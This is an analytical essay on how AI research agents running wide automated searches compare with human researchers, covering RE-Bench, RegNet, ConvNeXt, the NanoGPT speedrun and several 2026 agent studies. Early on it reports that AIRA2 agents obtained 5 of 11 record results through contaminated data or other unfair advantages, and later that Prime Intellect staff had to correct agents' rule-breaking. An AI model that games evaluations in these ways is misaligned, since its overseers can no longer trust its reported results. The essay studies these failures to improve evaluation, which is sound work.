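The more candidates a search scores, the more likely it is that one will benefit from a fault in the evaluator. If one candidate in 200 gets the top score because of a fault, a search with 512 candidates has a 92% chance of choosing such a candidate. Adaptive search can make this worse, because a candidate that scores highly this way becomes a parent and may pass on whatever triggers the fault. The formula for the true gain doesn't apply when the evaluator has such faults, and extra candidates can make the real result worse.

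Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on the 20 tasks of AIRS-Bench, which come from recent machine learning research. The system beat the published record on 11 tasks. The team then read all the solution code and found that 5 of the 11 results had integrity problems, such as contaminated data or another unfair advantage, though nobody had told the agents to cheat. AIRA2 ran in the same configuration as on the Kaggle tasks, so hidden labels were presumably in place but did not prevent this.

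Most of the six results without detected problems came from tasks where the agents trained models from scratch, including four on predicting molecular properties. The team describes the methods as skilful competition engineering rather than new ideas. The scores alone would not have separated these results from the flagged ones. The largest unflagged improvement on a published record was 29%, and one flagged solution improved on its record by 28%, from 0.78 to a perfect 1.0.

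### A procedure for choosing and reporting a winner

1. Before the search starts, divide the data into four parts: one for training, one for scoring during the search, one for choosing among the finalists and one for the final test. Keep related records together. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes an audio project in which each row held a pair of performances. No row appeared on both sides of the split, but the same performance could appear in a training pair and again in a held-out pair.

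2. Score every candidate with the same code on the same data, outside the candidate's control. Several different scores are safer than one, since a fault in one of them then gives a smaller advantage. In an automated research system that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog, the agent tries to improve its results on three to five benchmarks that measure the same problem in different ways, while separate benchmarks stay out of the search.

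3. Score about 30 random candidates twice. If the two sets of scores have a correlation near 0.9, use most of the budget for new candidates. If the correlation is near 0.5, keep a third to a half of the evaluations for re-testing. Thirty candidates give only a rough estimate, so repeat the check later with candidates that the search itself has produced.

4. Take the top 10% to 20% as finalists and add a simple baseline, such as a majority vote. Score each finalist several times on the third part of the data, with new random seeds, and choose by these new scores alone. The old scores are the ones that luck has already inflated.

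5. Read the code of the leading finalists and check their scores with a separately written evaluator. If a finalist fails this check, remove it and look for the same fault in the others.

6. Run the chosen candidate and the baseline once on the final test data. The winner's score in step 4 is still the best of several noisy scores, so it will be slightly too high. If the test result leads to any change in the candidate or in the rules for excluding data, the next version needs new test data. Retraining the winner on all the data may improve it, but it also creates a model that nobody has tested.

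7. Report how many candidates the search tried, including failed and disqualified ones. Give the winner's score from the search, from the re-test and from the final test, with confidence intervals, next to the baseline's scores from the same number of repetitions. The fall between the first score and the last gives readers an estimate of how much of the lead was luck.

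## Comparing a wide search with people who iterate

Comparing a search with people raises the same problems as comparing two searches, and some new ones. People and agents rarely get the same hours, feedback or number of tries. The most direct comparison so far is from November 2024, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

### RE-Bench: eight-hour attempts against pooled short runs

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from the evaluation organisation METR, contains seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a GPU program or tuning a small language model to answer questions. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. METR's agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, worked with the same starting code, scoring and time limit. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

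The agents made most of their progress early in a run, so METR let them divide a time budget into several short runs and keep the best score. Eight hours pays for one long run or 16 runs of half an hour. To estimate the expected best of k runs from n recorded ones, sort the scores from lowest to highest and give the i-th score the weight

C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

which is the chance that it is the highest in a random group of k.

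| Total time | Best agents compared with people |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 times the human score |
| 8 hours | Slightly below people |
| 32 hours | Half the human score |

The 32-hour human figure is the expected best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so both sides of the last row are best-of-k results. With ten attempts per task, roughly what RE-Bench had, the best attempt gets 40% of the weight in this estimate and the top three get 83%. A person who worked on one task for four days might have done better by building on the first day's results, or might have got stuck. The row compares four deep attempts with up to 64 shallow ones, and the deep attempts did better.

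The two-hour row probably overstates how well the agents do relative to people. All the human attempts were planned to last eight hours, so many people would still have been reading the code at two. Because the scale starts at zero, a small human score also makes the ratio of agent to human scores large.

The comparison did not equalize spending. METR estimated that the model calls for an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while it paid people about $1,855 on average for an attempt. The comparison also leaves out the work of creating the tasks. METR's staff chose problems that fit into a day, wrote the scoring code and supplied a working starting solution, all of which suits an agent that improves a score by trial and error.

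### RegNet: sampling widely so that people can think

Image-network design offers a different kind of comparison, because people returned to it after the big architecture searches. Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, used random samples to teach themselves about a space instead of to find a winner. They started with networks of four stages, where each stage has a number of blocks, a width, a bottleneck ratio and a group width. Those 16 settings allow about 10^18 networks. They then repeated these steps:

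1. Draw 500 random networks of about the same computational cost and train each for 10 epochs on ImageNet.
2. Plot the share of networks whose error falls below each level. The curve describes the whole space, where a search would report only its best member.
3. Look for something the good networks have in common and turn it into a rule, for example that all stages use the same bottleneck ratio.
4. Draw 500 networks that obey the rule, and keep it if the new curve is at least as good.

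The team found its most useful rule by looking at the best networks, whose widths grew almost linearly with depth. The final space, RegNet, has six settings and contains about 300 million networks. Each round of 500 short trainings used about as much computation as five ordinary trainings of ResNet-50, the standard hand-designed network. For a given network size, the team then needed only to take the best of 25 random draws from this space.

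RegNet combined wide search with human insight, and it suggests a way to do so with little compute. The search drew many independent samples, while people decided what to look for and which rule to try next.

### ConvNeXt: one change at a time

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, worked more like a single researcher. They started with a ResNet-50, which classifies 76.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly when trained with its original recipe. Retraining alone, with the recipe developed later for Transformers, raised accuracy to 78.8%. They then changed the design step by step, mostly borrowing from Transformers, and reached 82.0%.

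One step, moving a convolution earlier in each block, lowered the network's accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9% but saved computation. The team kept the change because it made larger filters practical, and these brought accuracy back to 80.6%. A greedy search that undoes every change that lowers the score would have rejected this step.

The table compares the results with those of EfficientNet, whose small base network came from an automated search. Liu and colleagues collected these accuracies, and each model family used its own training recipe.

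| Network | Origin | Multiply-adds (billions) | Images per second on a GPU | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Searched, then scaled | 4.2 | 349 | 82.9% |
| RegNetY-4G | Narrowed space | 4.0 | 1,157 | 80.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Step by step | 4.5 | 775 | 82.1% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | Searched, then scaled | 9.9 | 169 | 83.6% |
| RegNetY-8G | Narrowed space | 8.0 | 592 | 81.7% |
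| ConvNeXt-S | Step by step | 8.7 | 447 | 83.1% |

The searched networks are more efficient in multiply-adds, but ConvNeXt-S takes less GPU time than EfficientNet-B4 and is slightly more accurate. EfficientNet's designers had optimised for multiply-adds, so the search found networks that were efficient by that measure.

The training recipe explains much of the rest. When Radosavovic and colleagues trained both families with the same plain recipe, EfficientNet-B4 fell to 78.8% and RegNetY-4G reached 79.4%, although EfficientNet kept its lead among the smallest networks. Changing the recipe can raise or lower the same network's accuracy by 4 points, which is more than most of the gaps in the table.

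Nobody recorded how many experiments the ConvNeXt team ran or abandoned. The published path has about a dozen steps, compared with 20,000 networks for each of the large cell searches, but the unpublished attempts should be counted too. Both teams also started from years of other people's results, including the findings of the searches.

### The NanoGPT speedrun and Muon

Human-guided iteration is easiest to follow when many people work on one fixed target in public. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a GPT-2-sized language model (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The record started at 45 minutes in 2024 and, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025. It stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months.

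Progress resumed after an apparent plateau in June 2025 because people brought in ideas from outside the existing recipe. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and the time was under a minute and a half. The contest is itself a broad search in which people make the proposals, and its public record includes every success but not the failures.

The speedrun's best-known product is the optimizer Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in October 2024. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Muon starts from the running average of the gradient for a whole weight matrix. Such a matrix usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in most others. Muon evens out the pushes by applying a simple polynomial to the matrix about five times, which changes the strength s of each direction to

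3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, directions that started with strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are at about 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70. Directions that were very weak in the gradient now get nearly the same weight as the dominant ones.

Lion evolved from AdamW in a search that took about 3,000 TPU-days, but it did not displace AdamW. People developed Muon by drawing on earlier theory about matrix-shaped updates and testing their ideas on a task that takes minutes. Developers have since used it to train very large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. This is one pair of cases, and people have also proposed hundreds of optimizers that nobody uses. But Lion's search would have had trouble reaching Muon however long it ran, because Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole and the search worked with a list of mostly element-by-element functions.

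### Agents on the optimizer track

A later track of the speedrun keeps the model and data fixed and counts training steps instead of minutes. Participants may change only the optimizer, its schedule, the starting weights and some related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on this track for two weeks in the spring. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, or 580 GPU-days. The best run reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record at the time.

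The agents and the human contributors had the same target and had to pass a statistical test to rule out lucky seeds, but they had different help. The agents read other people's submissions, and the 2,930-step recipe uses several optimizer variants that contributors had just published. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but also to correct rule-breaking and steer an agent away from a method it kept repeating. When the staff required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

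The agents were good at combining and tuning known parts, which was enough to beat the record by 2%, but they were much less effective at replacing those parts. Staff also found that the agents dropped promising optimizers early because they had not retuned the learning rate first. Extra runs would only repeat this mistake.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test with newer models. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200 GPUs and without internet access. The agents started with a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better result existed. The latest human claim at the time was 2,600 steps.

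| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of that run | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |

The best run gained 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next week. Its progress slowed, but far less than that of the RE-Bench agents that gained little after the first hours. The winning run used about 70 GPU-days, an eighth of what the May project had used for a weaker result.

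When Prime Intellect gave every model the same number of experiments instead of the same amount of time, their ranking barely changed, so running more experiments does not explain why some models did better. Almost all the models tried similar ideas, but the stronger ones re-tested borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone. Careful researchers work this way when they run experiments in sequence, and agents can now do it too.

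The comparison with people is loose. Each model's result is the best of several runs, usually at least three, and the company extended the promising ones. The human figure comes from many contributors over months, was still an open claim, and may have had AI help. The company's test is also stricter, and to meet it the company had to raise the baseline from the public leaderboard's 3,250 steps to 3,290. The human result might worsen by a similar amount under the same test. On the other hand, the models could still draw on what they had read in training, even without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

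*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) helps separate having an idea from carrying it out. It turns 19 human records into tasks. An agent gets the previous record's code and must reproduce the next improvement, with or without a hint about what the person did. The difference between the two scores roughly measures how much the agent gains from being given the idea.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

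*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared automated researchers with people who work on AI safety. The automated researchers were agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, and they had to train small language models out of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes or giving in to a jailbreak. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

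For each of the problem's three to five benchmarks, the score measured the fraction of the gap a method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so it scored zero if any benchmark did not improve. It also scored zero if it significantly lowered the model's general ability.

Twenty-eight human researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and use AI assistants to find papers and write, but the concept had to be their own. The study's team implemented each idea, ran training with three random seeds, and scored the results with the same evaluator.

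The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average. With five agents, that is about 32 agent-hours. At the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, the model calls would cost about $130, excluding GPUs and the earlier literature review. Eight hours of human work on one idea, at $150 an hour, costs up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they are right not to. The human researchers wrote down a method that somebody else ran once, so they never saw a result and could not correct a problem such as a learning rate that was too high. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is inflated by selection noise. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Because the scoring rule turns a small failure into a zero, a single round of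 feedback might have rescued some of those ideas.

The test compares an expert's untested ideas with the results of a search that tested its candidates. It gives a good estimate of how useful an expert's first idea is when 150 tries are feasible, but a poor estimate of what an expert could do with the same feedback.

A second experiment in the study tested the role of insight more directly. The researchers started 30 agent runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each agent in teams of five a different human idea. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but that difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Teams without any human idea finished highest, though within the margin of error.

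Expert starting points may have added nothing because the agents already had most of the ideas the experts would suggest. Every run began with a review of the same published literature. On the deception problem, the best human idea and the best agent method both worked mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

The extra tries also seem to have stopped helping before the search ended. For two problems, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran independent audits, in which another model talks to the trained model for three turns. A lower score means a safer model.

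| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method was about as good as the winner on deception and nearly as good on prompt injection. With four methods per problem, this could be a true plateau or a rise too slow for the audit to detect. But the agents' lead over people was measured on the benchmarks they were optimizing for, and the audit suggests that part of such a lead doesn't carry over beyond them.

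People also did substantial work here, choosing and validating the benchmarks, writing the rules against cheating, and preventing the agents from accessing the held-out data. When the team had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the winning methods did not generalise.

### Published methods against three tests

A search can also be compared with published human methods instead of with people working on the problem. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 machine learning research tasks in 12 areas. In each task, an agent tries to improve one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function, which is scored in at least three settings. The agent can edit only that component, not the evaluation code, and a parameter limit stops it from winning with a bigger model. Each task also includes at least three human methods that run in the same code, and each method had to match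 its published performance there before the task was added to the benchmark.

For each metric, the worst human method scores 0 and the best normally scores 50. The best human methods average 42.6 overall because different methods win on different metrics. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 with its final submission. Two more tests closed about half of its initial gap to the best human methods.

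| Area | Best human method | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 43.8 |
| Systems and efficiency | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 34.4 |

The table uses the best of five models, chosen separately for each area, which slightly favours the agents. The agents led in the first four areas and trailed in the other eight, of which the table shows three.

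The agents and the published methods had the same evaluator, code and model size, but not the same amount of time. An agent had at most 20 actions and three tests, while a published method may represent months of work and has been selected over everything else its field tried. The human score is therefore the best result of a very wide search by people. But the agents could read the full code of the winning methods, so they didn't have to repeat that search.

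Lyu and colleagues tried many independent first proposals, longer runs of experiments, and an evolutionary system with separate populations. On simpler tasks, the first two often raised the best score, but the gains soon ran out. On the hardest task in the study, a complex deep-learning problem, none of the three matched the best human method. The evolutionary search kept or raised its scores on the two settings it had access to, but its scores on a third, hidden setting fell.

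Another of their experiments gave agents a choice that human researchers face when training is expensive. On five tasks about pretraining language models, agents could exchange two full-size test runs for up to 20 smaller ones, whose size and length they chose. Scores generally went down. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. People who have trained many models have some sense of which small experiments predict the results of large ones, and these agents seem to have had less of it.

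All of these models are from early 2026 or before, and the speedrun results suggest that the newest ones handle experiments much better, so the 6.6-point gap may already be smaller.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no automatic evaluator. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model calls, rented GPUs and the open web to write a paper on each. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

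They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ones. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both ended with most of their model budget unspent.

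In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than going back to a better idea. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

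The agents had the question, the authors' estimate of the computing needed, and a subject the authors had already judged worth studying. The authors had spent far longer on it and used far more GPU time. They also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach, although the flaws they list, such as hand-picked examples, are not matters of taste. The study covered two questions and five runs, including the early trials, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

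It also does not test breadth, because each agent wrote one paper. Fifty agents would have explored more directions, and one might have stuck with a good hypothesis, but somebody would have had to find that paper among the fifty. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the agents' reviewer was recognising poor work or would have rejected anything, because it never saw a good paper. Until someone shows that the reviewer can tell good papers from poor ones, people will have to pick the best of fifty papers themselves.

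### The case that breadth has caught up

When a score can be computed automatically in minutes or a few hours, agents now test more ideas in a day than an expert could in months. *"The Karpathy Loop"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days, which would take a person running five a day 140 days. An agent that learns from those results is no longer just sampling, so it matters less that many of its attempts are shallow. In 2024, people overtook agents at eight hours because the agents stopped improving, but some agents now keep improving for a week.

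The human advantage in ideas also looks smaller than people tend to assume. Starting from an expert's idea did not help Anthropic's agents. Chen and colleagues had language models rate each method's novelty from 1 to 100. On two problems, the human ideas averaged 36 and 41, and the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. When agents could train only methods that a judge found surprising, the winners' novelty ratings rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark scores were as good or better. In the audits, the novel method was much safer on one problem and worse on the other. Language models may be poor judges of novelty, but they rated the human and agent methods by the same standard.

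People who defend human insight often compare what an agent produces in a week with the best work a field has ever produced. RegNet, Muon and the baselines in MLS-Bench all came through a long process of selection. The median researcher, given the same task and the same week, might well do worse than today's agents.

### The case that it has not

Every clear win for the agents comes from a task where people had already decided what to measure and what could change. That decision is often the larger contribution. When a person rewrote the uncertainty inequality, the bound moved roughly twenty times as far as search had moved it in the old form. Muon came from a similar change of view. RE-Bench, the speedrun and the alignment study all start after the problem is set, so their human scores leave this work out.

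Agents also depend on a supply of human ideas to combine. The May speedrun agents fell behind when contributors published new methods and caught up by adopting them. Fable 5 came closer without the internet, but its components resembled published ones, and the human claim was still 126 steps ahead. The novelty result from the alignment study is some evidence against this dependence, but it came from problems with a lot of room for improvement. Forced novelty gained nothing on the optimizer track, which already incorporated the work of many specialists.

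Finally, the returns to wide search fall sharply when scoring takes a lot of resources or the score is misleading. In MLS-Bench, more search improved results in the visible settings but worsened them in the hidden one, and with no score at all, the agents stuck to weak projects. Much of research has these scoring problems. Better models or better automatic reviewers could plausibly fix them, given the speed of change since 2024, but that is still a forecast.

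The two sides disagree mainly about how much of research can be scored quickly and reliably, and no comparison of agents with people can settle that. An experiment could test their other disagreement, about what people would do with equal feedback. Anthropic's 28 researchers would get the same GPU and evaluator as the agents and, say, a second day to revise their ideas after seeing the scores. At the study's rates, that day would add at most $36,000 in fees for the 30 ideas. The agents' results should then come from fresh runs with new seeds, and the human results from the same number of finalists.
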